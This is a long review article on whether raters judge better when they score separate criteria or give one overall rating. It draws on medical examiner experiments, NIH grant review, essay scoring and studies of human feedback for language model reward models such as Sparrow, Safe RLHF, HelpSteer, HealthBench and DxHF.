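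Raters who used the whole form were also more likely to skip a dimension. Of these 23 people, 16 said nothing about at least one dimension for at least one candidate, compared with 5 of the 21 combined sets. This resembles the selective attention that the 2016 examiners described, but the raters may instead have tired of talking. Each short-form rater made only about 14 comments per candidate, half as many as a whole-form rater, so saying more about each dimension doesn't necessarily mean they had more mental capacity to spare.

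### Whether load explains the improvement

If shorter forms work by reducing cognitive load, raters who use them should show less of it. In the 2014 experiment, the students wore a forearm device that vibrated at random intervals, and they pressed a button to stop it. Slower responses would suggest a heavier load. The average response time was 874 milliseconds with the long form and 732 with the short one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups also scored almost the same (50.8 and 51.4) on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels.

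In *Optimizing assessors' mental workload in rater-based assessment*, Paravattil and Wilby (2019) reviewed six studies in health education, four of which measured workload. They were puzzled that none of the four showed a reduction in measured workload after examiners received training or a shorter list of dimensions, even though all three of Tavares's experiments found better ratings with fewer dimensions. In a commentary on the review, *The mental workload of conducting research in assessor cognition*, Gingerich and Yeates (2019) suggested that either the measures are too crude to detect a drop in workload or the theory about how load affects raters is wrong.

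The evidence against the load explanation is weaker than the review suggests. One of the four studies compared examiners with people doing another job, and another tested training. The review lists the 2016 experiment as the third study that found no reduction in load, but Tavares reports one. Examiners using the long form rated both the task's demands and their own effort at 6.1 on nine-point scales, while those using the short form rated them at 5.2 and 5.4. Both differences were statistically significant. The experiment with 44 students is therefore the only one in which a shorter form improved ratings with no sign of lower load, and it was small enough that it could have missed a modest effect.

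Self-reports are weak evidence too. People will probably say that scoring seven things is more demanding than scoring two, whether or not the extra demand harms their judgment. The examiners' answers support the premise that rating fewer criteria reduces load, but they don't show that load caused the worse ratings.

If overload is the problem, adding a distraction should also make ratings worse. In the first experiment, half the students had to keep track of the patient's condition and of an argument between the two actors. In the second, half the examiners had to score the actors' performances as well as the candidate's. Neither task had a clear effect on the ratings. The examiners later said they had blocked out the actors, sometimes without realising it until afterwards. Scoring the actors was extraneous load, which comes from the circumstances rather than the judgment itself, and the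 examiners seem to have avoided it by disregarding their instructions.

Another experiment in Tavares's thesis made the distraction harder to ignore. Twenty examiners scored candidates on seven dimensions, and half of them also had to play a member of the patient's family during the simulation. The examiners who acted made 12.2 comments per candidate, while those who only watched made 15.6, but the two groups gave similar scores. An extra demand that examiners can't avoid can evidently reduce how much they report.

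A pilot study by Aidan Byrne's group measured the load on examiners using checklists, but apparently didn't compare checklists with overall ratings. According to Paravattil and Wilby, the examiners all used checklists of 21 or 22 items, and the comparison group was 24 trainee anaesthetists doing different work. The examiners showed more load on both measures, which suggests that examining is demanding but doesn't show whether one overall scale would have been easier. Kogan, Hatala and colleagues (2017), in *Guidelines*, therefore appear to be mistaken in citing the study as showing that a checklist of more than 20 items put a greater load on examiners than a subjective rating scale.

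Examiners can make large errors with long checklists. *A pilot study of marking accuracy and mental workload* (Byrne, Soskova and colleagues, 2016) compared 20 examiners' marks with an expert standard on checklists of 24 and 26 items. The median error was 7% of the available marks, and the largest was 26%. Training did not improve accuracy, but examiners made fewer errors the second time they saw the same scenario. The study did not test a short checklist for comparison.

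Studies that did vary the length had mixed results. Byrne and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment in which accuracy fell from 82.75% with 5 items to 76.19% with 30. But in a 2015 experiment that Paravattil and Wilby describe, people using 20 yes-or-no items were as accurate as people using 40, and the two groups showed equal agreement among their members.

Paravattil and Wilby suggest that an examiner using a checklist with half the items must still follow the whole performance, whereas an examiner rating fewer dimensions can ignore parts of it. This explanation fits the interviews, in which examiners complained of having too much to watch and hear at once. It also suggests that examiners struggled more with keeping track of events than with weighing one quality against another. If so, these experiments provide little evidence about the trade-offs that make an overall judgment difficult.

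### Many criteria, few criteria and overall judgments

All three of Tavares's experiments compared rating many criteria with rating few, and raters did worse with the longer forms. No one gave a single overall verdict, so the experiments can't show whether split feedback is better than overall judgment. No one scored one criterion at a time either, since even the short forms had two.

For AI training, the results are therefore stronger evidence against long forms than for rubrics. A rater who scores a chatbot's answer on seven criteria in one pass is in much the same position as the examiners who used the long form. A rater who gives an overall verdict answers only one question, but may try to consider all seven qualities or focus on just two. The experiments don't show which raters would do, or whether their verdicts would be any worse.

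Raters also could not pause or rewind the videos, so they could not go back to anything they missed while thinking about something else. Raters can reread written answers, so splitting should do less to prevent missed details in them.

The two experienced raters who compiled the 2016 list of behaviours worked under easier conditions. They took one dimension at a time, paused and rewound as often as they liked, and then discussed their disagreements. People rating text could also make a separate pass for each dimension, but Tavares and his colleagues did not test whether ordinary raters would do better with several focused passes than with one unhurried pass.

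## Scoring the parts or scoring the whole: experiments in judgment research

Tavares's experiments left open whether scoring the parts works better than scoring the whole. Psychologists have compared the two since at least 1980 by having people rate lectures, conference talks, colleges and jobs. They call one overall rating holistic and a set of narrower ratings decomposed or disaggregated. Splitting the rating often raised agreement between raters. In several experiments, however, a formula combined the narrower ratings, while raters who gave an overall score had to combine their judgments themselves. A better result could therefore come from easier questions, the formula, or both.

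### Lectures on videotape

In *Distributional Ratings, Judgment Decomposition, and Their Impact on Interrater Agreement and Rating Accuracy*, Jako and Murphy (1990) had raters score videotaped lectures at three levels of decomposition, from broader judgments to narrower ones. Splitting the judgments increased both agreement between raters and accuracy.

The experiment also compared ratings on an ordinary scale with estimates of how often a lecturer did something effective or ineffective. Estimating frequencies improved neither agreement nor accuracy, so making the task more concrete was not enough by itself. But if a lecture's score is the sum or average of several narrow ratings, combining the ratings may have helped as much as narrowing the questions did.

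### Grant reviews at the National Institutes of Health

In the 1990s the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, considered replacing the overall score for each grant application with separate scores for different criteria. Reviewers were giving each application one score for scientific merit, from 1.0 to 5.0. In 1994 government auditors criticised NIH's review panels for using "unwritten criteria", notably an expectation of preliminary data. NIH's *Report of the Committee on Rating of Grant Applications* (1996) proposed that reviewers score significance, approach and feasibility separately, each from 0 to 7, and give no overall rating. If an institute needed a single number, a formula would compute it.

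The committee expected computed scores to be more valid than overall ratings. It also worried that reviewers who gave both would adjust their criterion scores to fit the overall verdict, and that an overall rating let reviewers consider factors nobody had agreed to count. Some members and consultants disagreed because they wanted experts to be free to weight the criteria differently for different applications, which a fixed formula prevents.

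NIH then ran a pilot on eight review panels, with about 182 reviewers and 450 applications, according to NIH's *DRG Advisory Committee Minutes* (1996). Reviewers organised their critiques by criterion and gave an overall score as usual. Random assignment determined whether they also scored the criteria with numbers, with letters or not at all. NIH could have compared scores computed from the numbers with the overall scores, but it evaluated the pilot through debriefings and questionnaires, which didn't test whether scoring criteria separately was more consistent. NIH's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Peer Review Oversight Group* (1996) record that reviewers liked organising critiques by criterion, because it made the reviews more focused and kept them from dwelling on technique, but were nearly unanimous against scoring the criteria.

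Keith Yamamoto, who chaired the advisory committee, objected that a formula would not be useful because the criteria were related to one another. An important question adds little to an application if the study can't be done, and a sum of separate scores can't reflect that. Cognitive load theorists make a similar point about studying interacting elements in isolation.

In 1997 Harold Varmus, then NIH's director, kept the overall score and told reviewers to address five criteria, whose weight could vary from one application to another. Many scientists had feared that a formula would take away reviewers' autonomy, according to NIH's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Peer Review Oversight Group (PROG)* (1997). By 2009 the assigned reviewers were also scoring five criteria, according to NIH's *Criterion Scoring*, but they still gave a separate score for overall impact, using their own judgment rather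 than a formula to combine the criteria.

The psychologist Hal Arkes, a member of the committee that had proposed the change, later complained in *The Nonuse of Psychological Research at Two Federal Agencies* that the agencies had neither followed nor tested suggestions from judgment research. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) write in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* that NIH refused because nobody had compared the two methods on scientific material, so they made the comparison themselves. People rated talks at scientific conventions, giving either one overall rating or one rating on each of five criteria. Rating the criteria separately produced higher inter-rater reliability in four of six sessions, significantly so in three, and the difference across all sessions was also significant. Separate ratings were also more reliable for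 posters, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Robyn Dawes had advised the NIH committee, so two of the three researchers were testing a method they had helped assess for NIH. The experiments measured only agreement, because no one had an independent ranking of the talks. Raters in the split condition gave no overall verdict, so the researchers had to calculate any combined score themselves.

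The split ratings also had a smaller variance in 35 of the 43 sessions. Averaging alone can reduce variance, so this may not be further evidence of consistency. If *m* ratings each have variance σ² and correlate with one another at ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)/*m*. For five ratings that correlate at 0.5, that is 0.6σ², a 40% reduction even if nobody rated any better.

### Easier ratings or better combination

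Psychologists call combining ratings with a formula "mechanical" and combining them in one's head "clinical," because early studies compared formulas with clinicians. A formula has two advantages that don't depend on how hard the ratings are to make.

It applies the same weights every time. A rater's priorities may drift during the day, and as the two answers about a cold showed, changing the weights can reverse the verdict even if the rater's view of each criterion stays the same.

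Averaging several ratings from one rater also lets errors cancel, just as averaging several raters does. Suppose an overall rating has a reliability of 0.5. If the rater instead scores five criteria that all reflect the same real differences between answers, with errors that are just as large but unrelated to each other, the average has a reliability of 0.83, even if no criterion is easier to judge than overall quality. In practice the gain will usually be smaller, because a rater who likes an answer may score it too high on every criterion, and averaging doesn't cancel shared errors.

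The 1992 dissertation *Effects of decomposition level on the intrarater reliability of multiattribute alternative evaluation* studied this averaging in theory and in an experiment. Participants evaluated six hypothetical jobs twice, two weeks apart, at four levels of detail, from one overall rating to ratings of twelve attributes that a formula combined. The average gap between a job's two scores shrank as people rated more attributes, though each further split helped less. The correlation between the two sessions did not improve significantly.

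Those two findings are compatible. If averaging halves both the differences between the jobs and the random variation in each job's score, the gap between sessions also halves, but the jobs are no easier to tell apart. A developer who trains a reward model on comparisons needs the outputs in the right order, and more consistent scores don't guarantee that. With only six jobs to rank, however, the correlation is imprecise and might not reveal a modest improvement.

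Researchers can best test how well people combine information by giving a person and a formula the same facts, such as a set of test scores, and comparing their overall conclusions, since neither then has an easier rating task. The NIH committee relied on such research, citing a 1989 review by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, when it argued that people judge the components of a decision fairly well but combine them unreliably. The committee also noted that raters commonly trust their overall ratings more than any formula, even where those ratings are less valid.

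*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. Combining ratings better can therefore raise accuracy without making any rating easier, and this probably explains some of the benefit of rating criteria separately. But researchers in these studies could check a formula's weights against outcomes such as a diagnosis. A developer who decides how much accuracy and tone should count gets the consistency of a formula without that check.

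To separate the two explanations, some raters must score the parts and then combine them in their heads. Cornelius and Lyness (1980), in *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses by job incumbents*, compared three strategies among 115 workers, who evaluated their own jobs on 13 scales on two occasions. In one strategy, a formula combined the part scores into an overall evaluation. Lyness and Cornelius (1982) studied the question again using simulated performance ratings. *Holistic versus Decomposed Rating Scales* (2003), a thesis on cognitive load in job ratings, cites both experiments as evidence that overall ratings don't necessarily put more load on raters than split ones, and that how the two compare depends on the measure of quality.

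Strategic Finance, a management accounting magazine, describes an experiment in which raters gave the overall ratings themselves, without a formula. 120 MBA students played a shop manager assessing two sales associates, one better at the current job and one better suited to promotion. Half gave each associate only an overall rating, while the other half also rated each performance measure separately. When the students didn't know that they would have to promote someone afterwards, the two groups' overall ratings were the same on average. Rating the measures separately could still have made the overall ratings more consistent, because two groups can have the same average while the raters in one agree more.

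Rating the measures separately did matter when the students knew about the promotion in advance. Those who gave only an overall rating scored the more promotable associate higher than those who also rated each measure. Some did so deliberately to justify the coming promotion, and others had unconsciously given more attention to the measures relevant to it. The separate ratings seem to have kept the overall rating closer to current performance. That is an improvement if the rating is meant to describe the current job, but an organisation looking for its next manager may prefer a rating that favours the more promotable associate.

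In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010) suspected that people like overall ratings partly because they make it easier to count something attractive that shouldn't count. When participants evaluated job applicants, they generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant information if they gave separate ratings. Yet participants in all three experiments preferred to give overall ratings, as did the NIH reviewers. People who work under such systems may not share that preference. In a survey of 54 supervisors and 52 subordinates reported in Strategic Finance, respondents generally preferred detailed evaluations, which they considered fairer and more informative, though slower.

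### Marking students' work

Educators face the same choice when they mark essays and practical tasks. They call scoring the parts separately "analytic" and scoring the whole "holistic". *Analytic Versus Holistic Scoring of Science Performance Tasks* (Klein et al., 1998) compared the two methods on hands-on science tasks from several school grades. Analytic scoring took readers much longer but increased their agreement with each other. However, students' average scores across all the questions in a task were equally reliable under both methods.

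The averaging argument predicts this, because errors in holistic scores can cancel across questions, just as errors in analytic scores cancel within a single question. Preference data usually contain only one judgment of each pair of answers, so there are no other questions to average over. A developer could instead use the time that holistic scoring saves to add more raters.

Analytic scores may also be worth the extra effort because they help teachers, or developers, see what to fix, which a single score can't do. In Waltman, Kahn and Koency (1998), *Alternative approaches to scoring*, raters used two methods to score six middle-school science tasks and overwhelmingly favoured the more analytic one as a source of information for improving teaching.

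Research on essay scoring shows a similar trade-off. Carr (2000), in *A Comparison of the Effects of Analytic and Holistic Rating Scale Types*, reviews the arguments for second-language writing. Scales with more parts generally produce more consistent totals, for the same reason longer tests do. They also take longer and cost more, and even critics of holistic scoring concede that it can come close in reliability. Carr suggests this may be because it is hard to design a workable scale with more than a few distinct parts.

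Content and organisation are especially hard to separate. The University of California, Los Angeles abandoned an earlier analytic scale partly because raters had trouble telling the two apart, though the scale's wording may have caused the confusion. Hamp-Lyons and Henning, whose 1991 study Carr cites, had similar problems with scales of five and seven parts. They suggested using only three parts, partly because of the cognitive load on raters.

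Other qualities often vary independently, and an overall score then hides the differences between them. In a study of 100 essays by advanced students of English, ratings of organisation and coherence had almost no correlation with grammatical accuracy (0.083). Two essays with the same overall score could need quite different corrections. Overall scores also don't always reflect the same qualities. Some research finds that holistic raters attend mostly to content and organisation, but in a study of intermediate learners, five countable features, including error rates and words per sentence, accounted for 84% of the variation in scores.

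Carr compared versions of UCLA's English placement test that used different essay scales. Changing from one type of scale to the other changed what the essay section measured, and could make total scores on the two versions incomparable. Similarly, if a developer switches from overall ratings to summed criterion scores halfway through collecting training data, the old and new scores may measure different things, even if both are reliable.

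### When narrower questions help

The benefit of splitting a judgment depends on the parts being simpler than the whole. In Sanchez and Levine (1994), *The Impact of Raters' Cognition on Judgment Accuracy*, 86 workers in three jobs rated either the tasks that made up their job or the job as a whole. Rating tasks helped when the tasks were less complex than the job. A layperson may find medical accuracy no simpler to judge than the whole response.

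The 2003 thesis tested cognitive load directly and found that splitting helped, made no difference or hurt, depending on the comparison. Its 303 students rated jobs on both 17 broad items and 160 narrow ones, with and without the extra load of memorising an eight-digit number to recall at the end. Without the extra load, raters agreed about equally on broad and narrow items. With it, agreement on the broad items was significantly lower than in the other three conditions, as the load argument predicts.

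A second measure suggested the opposite. Ratings made with and without the extra load correlated at 0.74 for the broad items and 0.66 for the narrow ones, so the narrow ratings were less stable. This doesn't prove that load affected them more, because people's ratings vary from one occasion to the next anyway. The comparison was also uneven, because students rating 160 items had to remember the number for far longer than students rating 17. But a developer faces the same problem, since dividing a judgment finely enough to make each question easy can make the whole job long and tedious.

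### Accuracy without a true score

Most of these experiments had no correct answers to compare the ratings with. The NIH committee acknowledged that scientific merit has no "gold standard", and that substitutes such as citation counts arrive years too late and only correlate with merit. It ran computer simulations in which it set the true merit of each application. But it defined that merit by the three proposed criteria, so the simulations could be used to compare formulas but not to test whether those criteria covered everything that made an application good.

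Agreement and repeatability are common substitutes. Arkes and colleagues tried two other standards in 2010, when they asked people to evaluate colleges described by four characteristics. Participants gave overall ratings and rated each characteristic separately. A formula then combined the separate ratings, using either equal weights or weights the participants had chosen.

One test was how closely the final scores followed the four characteristics. The combined ratings did better, but this test favours them almost by construction, because a sum of four ratings can hardly reflect anything else. An overall rating might account for how two characteristics interact, such as high fees and generous scholarships, which would weaken its fit to a simple weighted sum even if it improved the judgment.

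The other standard, participants' choices between pairs of colleges, was fairer to overall ratings. Choosing between two colleges is itself an overall judgment, so the combined ratings had no guaranteed arithmetic advantage. The combined ratings still matched the choices better than overall ratings did when there were 10 colleges, but not when there were 60. One possible reason is tedium, since rating four characteristics of 60 colleges takes 240 separate ratings.

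Matching people's own choices is a sensible standard when the aim is to find out what someone wants, as with colleges. It works less well for medical advice, because a rater may consistently prefer the wrong treatment.

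## Split feedback on language model outputs

AI developers have split feedback on language model outputs in two ways since at least 2022. Some split it by criterion, so that a rater judges the whole text on one quality, such as whether advice about a cold is accurate. Others split it by content, so that a rater judges one claim or passage at a time, such as whether five days of antibiotics would help the patient. Splitting by criterion gives the rater fewer qualities to consider but just as much to read. With splitting by content, the rater considers less text at once but may still have to weigh several qualities, because a single claim can be accurate but also unclear and irrelevant.

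Most developers who split feedback wanted to produce training data or a benchmark, not to test whether splitting works. They compared their method with overall judgments briefly or not at all.

### One rule at a time

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web for evidence. They wrote 23 rules for it, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". A participant saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then reported whether it had. Raters still judged helpfulness mostly as a whole, by picking the best of several replies.

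The researchers also checked whether specific rules work better than a general one. They collected 1,078 conversations in which participants tried to make an untrained version of the chatbot either break a specific rule or say anything harmful, with half the conversations devoted to each task. Raters then judged the conversations against both the specific rules and the general one, with two raters for each rule.

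Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which can be read like kappa), was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general rule. The confidence intervals (0.47 to 0.59 and 0.29 to 0.46) are close but do not overlap. Both figures come from yes-or-no verdicts on the same conversations, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons in AI research.

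The gain may have causes other than lower cognitive load. A specific rule also defines harm, so two raters who disagree about whether investment tips are harmful can still agree that the chatbot gave some. Since no rater checked a conversation against more than five rules, the combined verdict may also have drawn on several people's answers. Combining answers this way wouldn't cancel errors as averaging does, because one mistaken "yes" can change the verdict.

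Specific rules also changed what people looked for. Participants who targeted a particular rule were more likely to get the chatbot to break it than those who targeted harm in general, even though the second group's instructions included the specific harm rules. The second group seemed less likely to think of asking for financial advice, for example. Listing criteria for people evidently doesn't have the same effect as asking about each one.

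But in at least 19 conversations, about 3% of those that targeted general harm, participants got the model to produce a harmful response that no specific rule covered. Glaese and colleagues chose their rules to test the method, not to be complete, so other lists might leave smaller gaps. Still, they could find these gaps only because they had kept a general question about harm.

They then trained two classifiers to predict whether raters would find any rule broken. One checked a conversation against each rule, and the other scored the conversation as a whole. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, the first classifier ranked the pair correctly 85% of the time and the second 77%. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. Both classifiers learned from the same labels, so more consistent raters can't explain the gap. Giving the first classifier the rule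 each label referred to might explain it, but the researchers also built the two classifiers differently.

### Helpfulness and safety apart

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University asked raters for two preferences instead of one. In their example, a person asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer. A detailed reply follows the request better, but a refusal is safer. Raters who have to pick one reply must decide which quality matters more, and they may disagree. The researchers therefore had raters label each reply as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then rank the replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

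Raters also gave single overall preferences on replies from the first round of training. They agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.65% of overall comparisons. If raters choose each side equally often, these figures correspond to kappas (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23.

The researchers inspected a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of the split ones but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. This comes closest to a measure of accuracy, but it relies on the researchers' own opinion. They could also have rejected an overall label only because the rater had different priorities, which is hardly an error if nobody told raters how much safety should count.

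Better agreement on each criterion doesn't guarantee better agreement on which reply is better overall. If agreement on one criterion is independent of agreement on the other, two raters match on both only about 46% of the time (0.69 × 0.67), though not every mismatch would change which reply wins. Dai and colleagues set the priorities themselves during training, rewarding helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a limit.

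Instructions for a later project, *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), tell raters to ignore safety entirely when scoring helpfulness from 0 to 3. A detailed answer should score fairly high even if it raises ethical concerns, and a bare refusal should score 0. This score doesn't measure whether the chatbot should have answered, so a developer who trained on it alone would be rewarding detailed answers to dangerous questions.

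### Narrow scores with less agreement

Nvidia collected five scores per answer for its HelpSteer datasets. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from 0 to 4. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) kept these scales but used about 1,000 annotators and had at least three of them score each answer. They also used two answers per question instead of four to reduce annotators' cognitive load.

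Helpfulness is in effect an overall judgment here, and the other four scales are narrower. Raters agreed about as much on one of those four as on helpfulness, and less on the other three. If narrower questions generally improved agreement, raters should have agreed more on the four narrower scales.

| Scale | Agreement at first | Agreement in final data | Standard deviation of scores | Correlation with helpfulness |
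|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

The agreement figures are a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The first column is the better guide to how well people can make these judgments. The second shows agreement after Nvidia and its contractor clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators, kept the three annotations that agreed most and dropped answers whose helpfulness scores were too far apart. In total, they discarded about half of all annotations. The last filter also favoured helpfulness over the other scales.

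Annotators may have agreed little on coherence because there were few real differences to agree on, rather than because they judged it badly. The average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4. Tavares's experienced examiners had the same problem with candidates who performed alike. But whatever the cause, a reward model can learn little from a score that barely varies or that raters can't agree on.

Correctness scores, by contrast, vary a great deal, but they almost always rise and fall with helpfulness scores. The correlation is 0.94, so the two scores share about 89% of their variation. This may be because annotators reasonably found wrong answers unhelpful, or because a general impression of each answer shaped both scores.

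Nvidia then returned to overall comparisons. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators scored the two answers, then chose between them and explained their choice. Before any filtering, agreement on these preferences was 0.49, about the same as for the first helpfulness scores. The next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has more than 40,000 overall comparisons, each with a reason of a sentence or two, and no attribute scores. Nvidia put more effort into finding suitable raters for it, such as people with science degrees for science questions and software engineers for code.

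The team still used criteria but now left the splitting to a language model. For a companion dataset, more than 7,000 annotators had written a paragraph or so about each answer. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a model to turn these comments into yes-or-no judgments, such as whether the information was accurate. They preferred two options to a five-point scale because people differ over what separates a 3 from a 4. Three volunteers checked 126 of the judgments, and at least two of the three agreed with 88.9% of them.

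With free comments, annotators decide for themselves which qualities are worth mentioning, so a designer can't leave one off the form. But the researchers kept a judgment only if every other annotator of that answer had mentioned something similar, which reduced 1.2 million judgments to about 100,000. This filter removes rare insights along with odd opinions. If only one of three annotators knows that antibiotics don't work on a cold and comments on it, the filter discards the comment about the most important fault in Answer B.

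### Criteria written for one question

HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and an answer's score is its total divided by the maximum possible. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of these criteria. An answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

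Criteria like these combine both kinds of splitting, because each covers one quality and often one piece of content. They are also easier for non-experts to apply than broad criteria. A layperson may not know whether advice about a cold is accurate, but almost anyone can check whether it says that antibiotics don't treat viruses, because the physician who wrote the criterion supplied the medical knowledge. This works only for faults that the physician anticipated, and someone has to write new criteria for every conversation.

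In practice, a language model usually checks whether an answer meets each criterion. Agnoli and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 3,000 examples that physicians had also graded. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages how well two graders match on the criteria an answer meets and on those it doesn't. GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians was 0.707, slightly higher than the physicians' agreement with one another, which was 0.681.

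Physicians often disagree even about a single criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians and found that they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, two of them would agree in about 65% of cases by chance. Agreement of 77.5% therefore gives a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.36.

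The reasons for this disagreement are hard to find. Some physicians were stricter than others, but this accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgments. A few badly written criteria did not cause most of it either, since the criterion explained at most 7% of the variation in whether physicians split. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over borderline ones. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of a split, but explained only about 3% of the variation. Genuine medical uncertainty did not affect the odds.

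Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% of the variation in judgments as a sign of how much disagreement depends on the particular case. This overstates that dependence, because the 81.8% also includes variation that arises when some answers meet a criterion and others don't. Their model has no separate term for these real differences between answers.

The analysis also covers only 34 criteria that HealthBench applies to many conversations. Such criteria must be fairly general, and physicians might agree more on a specific one, such as whether an answer mentions that antibiotics don't treat viruses. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two experts graded answers to 101 tasks criterion by criterion and reached a kappa of 0.589. The subjects and raters were different, so this is only weak evidence that more specific criteria help. Neither benchmark's agreement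 study included overall verdicts on the same answers, so neither shows how much using criteria improved agreement.

Separate criteria show where answers fall short. Agnoli and colleagues graded the AI Overviews that Google displayed above its search results for 3,474 HealthBench questions in September 2026. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points overall, 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of the points for completeness. Where a physician had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained it. Developers could not tell from an overall grade whether to make the overviews longer or more careful.

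### One claim at a time

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested splitting by content with 160 people recruited online. Its interface uses GPT-4 to break two competing answers into claims that each contain one piece of information. For example, it turns one sentence about an actor into four claims: that he has acting roles, has written two short films, has directed two short films, and is developing a feature. The claims appear in two lists between the original answers. The interface shows less relevant claims in paler grey and draws lines between similar claims.

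The interface split up the reading, but raters still gave one overall verdict on which answer was more helpful and never scored individual claims. In terms of cognitive load theory, the interface mainly reduced extraneous load, as a geometry lesson does when it puts the explanation on the diagram.

Each participant compared five pairs of answers with the claims laid out and five without. They chose the correct answer 66.3% of the time with the claims and 61.6% without, a statistically significant difference that amounts to about one extra correct choice for every four people. Among the 138 participants who had not reported complete certainty, the gain was larger, at 6.4 percentage points, so those who were certain evidently gained less, or nothing. Several participants said they would use the claims for complicated questions but found them distracting for simple ones.

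Judgments took 18 seconds longer on average with the claims, but for uncertain raters, laying out the claims still looks more efficient than adding raters. If three people each choose correctly 61.6% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is correct about 67% of the time. That roughly matches what one person achieved with the claims, but takes three times the labour. The vote would probably do worse in practice because people tend to get the same difficult pairs wrong.

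How good this result is depends on what "correct" means. The reference answers came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people working for the AI company Anthropic had chosen the more helpful of two answers, so accuracy in this experiment means agreement with other people's overall judgments. A participant who used the claims to spot an error that the original rater had missed would count as wrong. The experiment also used only ten pairs, so one bad reference answer would affect a tenth of all judgments. The researchers removed questions that required professional knowledge, so the result may not apply to medical advice.

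A follow-up study with 36 people tested which features helped. Participants were right 66.7% of the time with the full interface, 65.7% without the lines between claims and about 63% without the grey shading. Participants made 108 judgments with each version, so the first two figures differ by one correct choice.

Shi and colleagues also simulated raters. A language model scored the helpfulness of either whole answers or separate claims from 0 to 1. A simulated rater preferred answer A to answer B with probability σ(β(*s*(A) − *s*(B))), where σ is the same S-shaped curve that reward models use, *s* is an answer's score, and β is how reliably the rater follows the scores. Splitting answers into claims improved accuracy when β was low, and the researchers concluded that it helps unreliable raters most.

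The experiment with people is better evidence than this simulated result, which may partly come from how the scores are combined. The paper describes an answer's score as the average of its claims' scores, but the printed formula adds them, which widens the gap between answers. If answers A and B have ten claims each and each of A's claims scores 0.1 higher, the gap is 0.1 with averaging and 1 with adding. When β is 2, the simulated rater then picks A 55% of the time with averaging and 88% with adding, although the claims are no easier to judge.

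The researchers say that their interface is not suited to judging coherence, tone or style, which are properties of the whole text. One participant warned that analysing the claims could mislead anyone who didn't also read the full answers. Raters can always read them, but the model's choice of which claims to print in grey may still influence them. If the model greys out the sentence about antibiotics, a hurried rater may never consider it.

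In machine translation, annotators using Multidimensional Quality Metrics mark each error in a translation and label its type and severity, and a formula converts the marks into a score. In Error Span Annotation, annotators also mark errors by severity, but then give an overall score themselves. Going through the details before judging the whole is close to the two-stage method that cognitive load research supports for learning. Error marking suits faults with a definite location, such as a mistranslated word, but a translation with no marked errors can still read badly.

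### What a reward model learns from split feedback

Research on text, including Wu and colleagues (2023), suggested that reward models learn more from feedback on specific aspects of an output, known as fine-grained feedback, than from a single score. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) expected the same for AI-generated images, but their results were mixed.

The study used about 5,000 images, each scored by nine people for how well it suited its description and a particular purpose, such as a T-shirt. One reward model learned to predict the average of these overall scores directly. Others first predicted separate attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or showed the right objects, and then combined them with a weighted sum. The direct model was better at predicting people's scores for new images. It was also cheaper, assuming each extra attribute costs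 as much to collect as an overall score.

The experiment provides little evidence about human raters, because AI models supplied the attribute labels. It does show the risk of leaving out relevant attributes. The two-stage models could use at most twelve attributes of an image, so they missed whatever else people had liked or disliked. In a second, artificial experiment, where the researchers knew exactly which attributes mattered, fine-grained feedback did help.

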